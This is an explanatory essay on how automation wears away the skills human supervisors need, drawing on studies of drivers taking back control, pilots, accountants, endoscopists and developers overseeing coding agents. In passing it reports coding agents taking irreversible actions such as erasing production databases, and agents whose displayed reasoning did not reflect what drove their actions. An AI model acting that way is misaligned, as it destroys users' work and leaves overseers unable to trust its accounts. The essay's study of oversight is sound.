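# How automation erodes the skills that human oversight depends on, in driving, programming and education

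## What must a human supervisor of an automated system be able to do?

A person who supervises an automated system watches it carry out a task, steps in when it goes wrong and is responsible for the result. Pilots have long worked this way with autopilots, and plant operators with automatic process control. Drivers now do the same with cars that steer themselves, programmers with software that writes code, and students, less obviously, with reports that an AI system has drafted for them.

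Human oversight only works if the person has supervisory capacity, which is the ability to notice that the system is wrong, work out why, and correct it in time. People build this capacity largely by doing the task themselves, and automation takes that practice away. The resulting loss is called deskilling. It includes skill decay, where a person loses an existing skill through lack of practice, and failed skill formation, where a person never acquires the skill because the system did the work they would have learned from.

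### The driver, the developer and the student

Carmakers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE, an engineering standards body, launched in 2014. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The driver remains fully responsible for driving, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout with the SAE wording, states that this holds even when the driver is not steering and has both feet off the pedals.

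At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives and monitors the road, and the person may look away until the car issues a takeover request, which means they must resume control. The person has less to do for most of the trip, but the takeover itself is much more demanding. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), manufacturers are liable while a Level 3 system is active, but a law-journal article that Reuters cited in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance 'eyes-off' driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) found that liability was still unclear.

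Almost every assisted-driving system on sale in February 2026 was Level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have offered Level 3 in the United States, had just halted its programme there. Other carmakers still plan to offer Level 3. GM intends to start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

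A developer may supervise a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes and changes code over many steps with little human input. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent takes a task in ordinary language, explores the existing code, runs commands and edits several files. The developer's formal responsibilities vary from project to project. For the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the *AI Coding Assistants* guidance allows only a human to add the sign-off line that certifies a contribution. That person is responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code, for its licensing and for the contribution as a whole.

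A supervisor also has to approve a coding agent's actions, not just its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, treats assurance of the actions an agent takes while producing code as separate from assurance of the code itself. Some of those actions take effect before anyone reviews them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists irreversible errors that range from deleted local files to production databases erased by an agent.

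The student's duty is looser, since schools and courses write their own rules about AI. But a student who hands in a report puts their name to it, and an examiner may ask why it uses a particular method or where a figure comes from. A school also assigns the report mainly so that the student will learn by writing it, whereas an employer wants the code itself and a driver wants to arrive.

### What supervision consists of

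The classic description of supervising a machine comes from Thomas Sheridan's work on systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's supervisor plans, teaches the system what to do, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. To test how well this fits coding agents, Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and asked each to draw the process. Two of their changes to Sheridan's scheme bear on skill. They added a stage of waiting alongside monitoring, because developers did not watch the agent all the time (one mentioned watching YouTube), and they made checking the finished work a separate stage. A developer who has been waiting starts that check without having followed the agent's work.

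Those stages of work depend on five abilities: following what the system does, noticing an error, diagnosing it, correcting it in time, and explaining the decision. Each ability develops through a somewhat different kind of practice.

To follow the system, a supervisor needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) relies on this idea. A driver who stares at the road but does not anticipate that a lorry is about to pull out lacks the last part. Being in control builds situation awareness, but this takes time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of manually controlled plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of what the process is doing.

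To notice an error, a person needs to know what to expect from the output. In some chemical processes, the monitor has to know how the readings should change over time. In programming, the expectation is the developer's own intent. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed reviews the output for differences between intent and result, because the agent fills gaps in the plan with guesses. People develop such expectations by doing the task often enough to learn what is normal.

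Supervisors diagnose faults using a mental model of how the system works. Bainbridge wrote that operators who have figured out a plant for themselves hold a set of propositions about how it may behave, which they use to generate strategies to try. This knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on how well it worked. Someone taught it in a classroom without exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. The relevant practice is finding faults, such as tracing a bug or an odd result to its cause.

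A supervisor needs fluency to correct a system in time, and fluency comes from repeated hands-on control. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators took few actions and the output changed smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. The time available for correction differs widely between the three settings. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, told Reuters that a Level 3 car must keep driving for at least six seconds after its warning, and probably much longer. A developer can usually hold a change back for as long as necessary, and either prompt the agent again or repair the code by hand. Hand repair may be the rarer choice. Park and colleagues coded 1,114 excerpts about supervision from Reddit threads, of which 366 concerned review and 40 concerned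 manual fixes, though forum comments are a poor measure of how often people do something.

Being able to explain the work matters most for the student and least for the driver. This ability comes from making the choices oneself. A student who tried two methods and dropped one can say why. Some developers keep part of the work for this reason. One in the Reddit threads still codes the difficult architectural decisions personally because it forces them to understand what the agent is building. The system's own explanation is a weak substitute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which the reasoning agents displayed did not reflect what drove their actions.

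### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge's paper on process plants with some examples from flight decks, begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever they know how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks. Under the usual approach, those tasks include responsibility for abnormal conditions, so the operator loses the routine work but keeps the rare, hard cases.

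Running a plant by hand used to prepare operators to take over when something went wrong, but with automation they watch it instead. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to do and when, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. A process that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it and calls for unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average, but lack of practice has made them less skilled. If the plant responds oddly, they may also be unable to tell whether the cause is the fault or their own clumsy correction, a problem that a practised operator would mostly avoid.

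Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge noted some concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If that is right, an automated system can look well supervised for years, and the weakness shows only when its first supervisors retire. Bainbridge offered no data on this. Programming is a natural place to test it, because many senior developers learned to program before coding agents existed, while their successors are learning with these agents.

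Bainbridge thought these problems remained even when a supervisor only had to watch and call someone more expert if something looked wrong. The expert would still need practice. Research on vigilance had also found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

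The most serious difficulty arises when a computer is installed because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. No person can then check in real time that it is following its rules. The human supervisor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and may have to rely on the same judgement that the computer was meant to replace. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".

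Bainbridge acknowledged that the argument does not cover every machine. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down and nobody has to take over. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, only a reliable automatic response will work, however skilled the operator. Systems that raise frequent alarms keep their operators in practice. The problem is therefore worst for the most successful automation, which may need the greatest investment in training. Automation also did not always hurt performance in the experiments that Bainbridge reviewed. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator.

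It also relies on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Thirty-five years later, Merat and colleagues still described the idea that automation compromises drivers' ability to intervene as common but lacking concrete evidence. Writers on AI have been less cautious. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the original warnings still apply and adds five new ironies specific to AI. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing AI agents itself degrades the capacities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and measurements in each setting are needed to establish how far its claim holds for drivers, programmers and students.

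### Four reasons why a supervisor fails

A supervisor may let a serious error through for several reasons. Most of them appear in Bainbridge's paper, and it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies.

The supervisor may never have learned the skill. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a new task with an agent from the start won't develop the foundations of expertise in it. Such a person needs to learn the task from the beginning, because a refresher course is for people who have already learned it.

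A supervisor's skill may also have decayed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point loses the ability to recognize a strategic omission. Renewed practice may restore that ability.

In other cases the person still has the skill but does not use it. This can happen when they are out of the loop, meaning that they are not following what the system is doing. Merat and colleagues describe a continuum on which a driver can be in the loop (controlling the car and monitoring the situation), on the loop (monitoring only) or out of the loop (not monitoring). A Level 2 driver should stay on the loop for the whole trip, while a Level 3 driver is out of the loop by design until the system asks them to take over.

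The other way is automation bias, in which a person defers to a system and so accepts its wrong output or misses what it fails to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found this bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and found that training and instructions do not prevent it. That last finding is the main reason for separating deference from lost skill, since even a well-practised supervisor can accept an error. In interviews with 17 developers, Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded working shortcuts that included treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Most of these developers had programmed for seven or more years, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

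The last possibility is that the work has become more than any person can check. Bainbridge's impossible task is an example. With coding agents, the obstacle is often volume. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. More practice will not fix this. Either the system has to change, or the organisation has to stop relying on the person to check the work. The system could, for instance, make decisions at a pace and by methods that a person can follow, though Bainbridge admitted that this may not be the most technically efficient approach. The limit depends partly on how much time the employer allows. A developer who could check a large change in a day may be unable to do it in ten minutes.

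| Reason for failure | Driver | Developer | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill never formed | Learned to drive in a car that did most of the steering | Has never traced a fault without an agent | Never did the analysis that the report describes |
| Skill decayed | Drove well for years, now seldom drives by hand | Used to write this kind of code, now only approves it | Could do the calculation last year and has left it to AI since |
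| Skill intact, but out of the loop or deferring | Looks up from a phone at the takeover request | Approves the change because the tests passed | Could spot the false claim but trusts the draft |
| Work beyond anyone's checking | Has less time than any driver would need | Receives more code than anyone could read by the deadline | Submits an analysis too large for anyone to verify by hand |

An observer who sees only the missed error can't tell which row explains it. A rough test is to give the person the faulty work again and warn them that it contains an error. If they now find it in the time the job allows, they had the skill but weren't using it. If they don't, they may have lost the skill or never had it, and their record before automation should show which. If good specialists also fail under the same conditions, the problem is the task.

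In real cases, lost awareness of the situation and decayed skill often occur together. A driver who gets a takeover request after an hour of reading has lost track of the traffic, and may also have driven very little by hand that year. Either would slow the response, so a slow takeover alone does not show that the driver's skill has decayed.

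## By what steps does automation wear away a supervisor's skill?

Automation usually takes over parts of a job and leaves the person in place. An airline pilot whose autopilot flies most of the route still makes decisions and lands safely, but practises less and gets less feedback on their own judgement. Knowledge the pilot seldom uses starts to fade. Good results with the automation hide the loss. When the pilot next does the task by hand, it feels harder, which is a reason to leave more of it to the machine.

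The idea that unused skills fade is well supported, because psychologists have studied it for over a century. The evidence for the other steps is thinner and comes mainly from a few studies of pilots, accountants and doctors.

### Less practice and less feedback

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, questioned 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by the basic instruments. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp, but left on the flight director, a display of the control movements the computer recommends. Only two ever practised with both off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route. Much of their hand-flying therefore meant following a computer's instructions.

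Automation reduces feedback as well as practice. Someone who works unaided commits to an answer and then finds out whether it was right. If they see the system's answer first, they never learn what they would have concluded alone. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) cites earlier reviews that linked missing or inadequate feedback to the loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a relevant experiment in fact-checking. Some participants would see the AI's verdict first, others would record their own judgement before seeing it, and all would later judge new claims without the AI. The comparison would show whether committing to an answer first protects later performance, but not why.

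People can also learn the wrong thing from a faulty system. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls it mis-skilling when a clinician absorbs erroneous AI output without checking it and develops distorted skills as a result. This can happen to experienced people as well as trainees.

### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and took a test later. On average, scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). The loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks, which involve problem-solving and decisions, and 0.75 for physical tasks. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person returning to a cognitive task would beat about one in eight of the people who had just finished training. The average person returning to a physical task would beat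 a little under one in four.

Accuracy also suffered more than speed, with a loss of 1.00 compared with 0.32. Checking code or a report is cognitive work in which being right matters more than being quick, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. But the comparisons overlap, because 95 of the 109 results for cognitive tasks measured accuracy, compared with 50 of the 69 for physical tasks. Part of the gap between cognitive and physical skills may therefore come from how researchers measured them.

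Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data, and only three results involved a gap of more than a year. The losses were larger after one to two weeks (1.52) than after one to three months (0.65), presumably because researchers used different tasks for different gaps.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of 457 reports, gives a better idea of how fast unused skills fade. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People who did not use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after 13 months.

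These rates apply only to skills with a physical component. Tatel's 2023 dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which preceded the 2025 analysis, does not count reciting a procedure or recognising the right answer as a procedural skill. The six-and-a-half-month figure is therefore not a sound basis for predicting when a programmer will lose the ability to review code. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from research relevant to workplace training, does cover mental tasks. It found an average loss of only 0.38, but losses were again greatest in tasks with moderate mental demands and hardly any physical ones. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

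People can also relearn quickly. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, revisited a 1958 experiment in which participants spent one or eight hours practising how to hold a model aircraft steady. Those who returned after a year or two did worse at first than when they had stopped, but recovered in about 15 minutes. An accountant with a week to spare has time to relearn a skill, but a pilot with a failing instrument does not.

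### What pilots kept and what they lost

All these figures are for people who had stopped practising. Arthur and colleagues even excluded studies in which participants mentally rehearsed the task during the gap. A supervisor, however, can follow the task while the machine does it. A pilot who checks each of the computer's turns against the chart is still rehearsing navigation. Casner and colleagues tested whether this preserves skills by putting their 16 pilots in a simulator and removing the automation piece by piece.

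The pilots still flew well by hand. On arrival, with only the basic instruments, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities. However, in one of the two hand-flying set-ups, they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 after abandoning a landing. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one pilot did so without a significant error.

| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
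|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 |

The pilots could still operate the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, keep track of their position and work out what came next, all of which the computer normally makes easy.

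The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings for them. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had a working one, and only nine diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. The pilots had kept their ability to notice a fault better than their ability to correct it in time. Those who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

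An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes during normal flight whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose them if they don't. But easily distracted pilots would also make more mistakes during the test, whatever their underlying skill, so the study can't distinguish lost skill from distraction. It had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and no earlier scores for the same pilots.

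Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found less reassuring results for hand-flying. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach manually on basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Regulators already require some recent practice from pilots and reactor operators.

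De Winter and colleagues object that the long-haul and short-haul groups flew aircraft of different types and weight classes, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to practice. They also point out that the evidence for deskilling among pilots is correlational. A proper test would need one group to give up automation for a long period while another kept using it, which is difficult to arrange.

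The two studies of pilots are compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. A modest loss of precision would show up in Haslbeck and Hoermann's scores but hardly at all in Casner's counts.

### Why the loss goes unnoticed

People who stop doing a task know that they are out of practice. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that users of an AI assistant lack this clue. A surgeon who operates every week with an assistant's guidance no longer exercises certain mental skills, such as finding landmarks in complicated anatomy. But the operations keep succeeding, so the surgeon has no reason to ask how they would have gone without the assistant.

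Learners may similarly mistake the assistant's understanding for their own. They may also think they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the assistant offered.

Macnamara and colleagues expect AI assistants to cause more decay than older automation did, because the assistants take over judgement and because cognitive skills fade faster. This is a reasonable inference, but their paper is theoretical, and they knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect users' skills.

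There is some evidence from aviation that people overestimate how much skill they have kept. In a study described in Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate.

People who worry about deskilling in general may still not know which of their own skills they have lost. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

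Sometimes people discover that they have lost a skill only when the system that replaced it is removed. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, its accountants had used a specialised program to track the firm's fixed assets, calculate their depreciation and prepare related reports. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system, and the accountants had to do much of this work by hand, typically in a spreadsheet. They had lost some of the necessary expertise and had to relearn complicated procedures that nobody had needed to know under the old system, and they thought mistakes were likely.

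The researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people, including two at the company that sold the program. Only a few interviewees handled fixed assets themselves, and nobody had tested the accountants before or while they used the program. The study is good evidence that a loss can stay hidden for years, but it can't show how large the loss was. In a firm that has automated a task for so long, some accountants may also never have learned to do it by hand.

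### How lost skill leads to more delegation

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) models how skill erodes, using a case study of accountants who had lost their automated software. Reliance on the software had made both the accountants and their organisation complacent. The accountants then paid less attention to what the software was doing, put less effort into maintaining their own competence and assessed the software's output less carefully. One accountant recalled that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". As their skill eroded, they became less able to work without the software, and neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed.

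The researchers built this model from interviews and asked professional accountants whether it matched their experience. They did not measure skill and delegation over time, which they would need to do to show that a loss of skill leads to more delegation. Other support for this step is indirect. De Winter and colleagues cite earlier work that names low skill and low confidence as possible causes of over-reliance, since unskilled operators may delegate more easily. They also cite interviews in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they had to drive a manual car again.

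The cycle can occur even when nobody is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which an organisation foresees that its staff will lose skill but still cuts back on practice, because human skill adds less while a good automated checker is working.

### What happened to endoscopists after AI arrived

Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, comparing the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The AI was available only on some days, so they still did many procedures without it.

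The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval for this drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop matters to patients because it means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer colonoscopies per thousand.

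But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop. There was no parallel group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. The review lists a general trend over time, the season and the mix of patients as possible causes. If the patients who came on days without AI were healthier than those of the previous three months, doctors would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't declined. The association persisted when researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

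Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They performed 648 unaided colonoscopies in those three months, whereas most research on skill decay examines people who stopped practising completely. For doctors with so much experience, a change in attention or effort seems at least as plausible as forgetting. The study suggests that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it.

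Later writers have treated the result as a warning that needs confirmation. Trattner notes that the study does not separate the effect of exposure to AI from other changes over time. Gan and Gan note that it does not separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. The review's search found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

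Studies of other tasks have had mixed results. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), which Trattner describes, people checked claims with an AI's help. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI declined over the weeks, but this study also lacked a comparison group without AI. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI help improved performance in a decision-making task and detected no loss of skill afterwards. Skill loss may depend on the task, how long people use the AI and how much of the thinking they continue to do.

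### Lost skill, lost awareness and deference

An endoscopist who misses an adenoma while using AI may have lost the skill to spot it, let their attention drift, or dismissed a doubtful patch because the AI didn't mark it.

Gan and Gan credit Endsley and Kiris (1995) with distinguishing awareness of the current situation from practised skill. A person who is out of the loop may recover fully after having time to look around, but someone whose skill has decayed can have all the information and still not know what to do with it.

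A person with automation bias may defer to the system despite having both the information and the skill to judge for themselves. A related problem is complacency, or checking a system too little because it has usually been right. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which operators who more often followed wrong advice were less likely to check the raw sensor data.

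The harm from such reliance depends on the quality of the system. According to Macnamara and colleagues, reviews of the research found that automation begins to help more than it hurts at about 70% accuracy, at least when people are busy. Some people kept relying on systems so inaccurate that they would have done better with none. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the same bias in experts, so such a mistake is weak evidence of how skilled a person is.

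Macnamara and colleagues distinguish these problems by what happens without the tool. Bias and complacency disappear, but lost skill does not come back. The accountants' case fits lost skill, because they still had to relearn the work after their software was gone and they had nothing to defer to.

The colonoscopy result is harder to classify. These doctors also worked without the tool and carried out the whole procedure themselves. But if the authors are right about motivation and focus, a habit of relying on the AI can persist when it is switched off. A doctor with that habit would do badly without the tool despite still having the skill. Distinguishing this habit from a real loss of skill requires a test designed to do so.

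## What happens when a driver has to take back control?

Researchers have timed the return to manual control more closely in driving than in programming or education. When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver may be in the middle of a film and has only a few seconds to understand the situation and act. Most takeover experiments test this after a few minutes or an hour of automation. They measure how well a disengaged driver resumes control, so they don't show whether months or years of automation erode driving skill.

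### From the signal to a steady car

For *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues filmed 17 drivers taking back control on a test track in Sweden. The drivers were playing a game on a tablet when a tone sounded, the seat belt tightened and a dashboard message announced that the autopilot was ending. Most had looked up and put their hands on the wheel within about two seconds, though they usually checked the dashboard before the road. They had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation, and most had done so about three seconds after the signal.

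A driver who has just taken back control of the car may not yet understand the traffic. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), a standard procedure for testing takeovers in a simulator, divides the process into perception, awareness, decision and action. A driver who looks up and sees a broken-down lorry still has to check whether the next lane is free, choose between braking and changing lanes, and then carry out the manoeuvre.

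Heavier traffic makes it harder to take back control. In one experiment included in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers' takeover times increased by about as much.

Drivers return their hands to the wheel faster than they return their attention to the road. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a study on real roads in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving.

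The driver also has to steady the car. In manual driving, people look where they want to go and their hands follow. Automatic steering breaks this link between gaze and hands, according to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, which cites an experiment on avoiding obstacles. Drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed this last stage separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

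### Takeover time and takeover quality

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree on when manual driving starts. Some measure to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues measure to the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

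Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control in a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, which Liang and colleagues use as a reference. A car travelling at 120 km/h would go 91 metres in that time. Suppose a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane and the request to take over comes when the car is 200 metres away, six seconds before it would reach the vehicle. If the car holds its speed until the driver takes over, and the driver then brakes hard (at 7 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road), the car needs another 79 metres to stop.

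| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the average) | 91 m | Stops 30 m short of the vehicle |
| 4 seconds | 133 m | Hits it at about 48 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 167 m | Hits it at about 91 km/h |

The driver might steer around the obstacle, and a real Level 3 car may slow down by itself before the driver takes over. Still, the example shows why an average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. Some responses are much slower than average, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

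Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking back control. Researchers judge it by how sharply the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to a collision and whether it hits anything. A common measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers who get little warning respond sooner but tend to overreact, while those with more time take over later and drive more steadily. Ranking drivers by takeover time alone would therefore favour some of the worst takeovers. More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a request to take over for a false alarm if it comes long before any visible problem.

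Drivers' personal habits also affect how they take back control. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024), in *Once a driver, always a driver*, first measured how 38 Porsche employees drove by hand in a simulator, including how much distance they kept and how quickly they changed lanes. The same people later watched a comedy series while the simulated car drove itself at 130 km/h, and took back control six times ahead of roadworks. Their manual driving style predicted how they took over, even after the researchers allowed for driving experience. A late or gentle response may therefore be how that person always drives, so researchers need to know how the person drives by hand before attributing it to automation.

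### An hour in a simulator and 14 minutes on a track

Longer periods of automation might make takeovers worse. Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues (2019), in *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, tested this with 30 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes, while they watched a film of their choice. Each period ended with a takeover request. After the hour, drivers reacted more slowly, swerved more sharply to avoid an obstacle and were drowsier than after a short period. Pipkorn and colleagues put the delay at about half a second.

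The same people did better after ten minutes of automated driving than after an hour. Nobody forgets how to drive in that time, so drowsiness and lost awareness of the traffic are much likelier explanations than skill decay. Bourrelly and colleagues also suggest breaking up a long automated drive into several short ones, which would make little sense as a remedy for decayed skill.

The test-track drivers coped better. In the experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, each person followed another car around the track and met the same simulated road-work zone, a narrow path between cones, after 4.5 minutes of automation and after 14 minutes. They also drove through it by hand for comparison. The automation was a pretence: a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. (Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up, and most of the studies in real cars use one.)

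All 17 drivers switched off the automation well ahead of the cones, and none crashed. They started steering slightly earlier than when they had been driving by hand. After automation, their top speed near the cones was a little higher, about 68 km/h compared with 65, and they accelerated somewhat harder. Their driving was not clearly worse after the longer period of automation than after the shorter one.

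The length of automated driving did affect the takeover itself, which took an average of 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes and 2.91 seconds after 4.5 minutes. Most of that gap came from four drivers who let go of the buttons too soon and had to try again. Without them, the average after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the mistake to unfamiliar controls rather than fatigue, since drivers are used to clicking such buttons, not holding them down. A carmaker could fix that problem by changing the button.

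Several differences between the two experiments could explain why only the simulator drivers got into difficulty:

- **Warning time.** Drivers in both studies got a signal roughly ten seconds before they would reach the obstacle, so the total warning does not explain much. But on the track, the car in front hid the cones for the first five to seven seconds. Nearly everyone had their hands on the wheel and the automation off before there was anything to avoid. In many simulator studies, the request and the hazard appear together.
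- **Familiarity.** The track drivers had already been through the cones twice and knew what was coming.
- **The activity.** A film is passive and can send people to sleep, whereas a game probably keeps them alert, even if it takes their eyes off the road just as much.
- **Simulator or real car.** Most simulators do not reproduce the forces that drivers feel when they brake and steer. People may also take more care in a car that can hit something. The track study had a gentler task as well, at 60 to 70 km/h, while simulator studies often use a broken-down vehicle at over 100 km/h.
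- **Length of automation.** Fourteen minutes may be too short to make a driver drowsy.

The last of these has the best support. Pipkorn and colleagues point to an earlier study that compared about five minutes of automation with 15 to 20. Like theirs, it found no effect on driving, even though drivers had only six or seven seconds' warning. Another study compared 25 minutes with 50 and found worse driving after the longer period, so the harm seems to appear somewhere beyond 20 minutes. But no one has tested this by giving the same drivers an hour of automation on the track with the same cones.

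### What drivers do on public roads

Practice helps with the takeover procedure. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023), 20 people drove through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in a Wizard-of-Oz car. They needed less time to resume control as they gained experience with takeovers, and the after-effects on their manual driving were close to negligible. If drivers improve this much during a drive, a slow first attempt is weak evidence about their driving skill, because they are still learning how to use the system.

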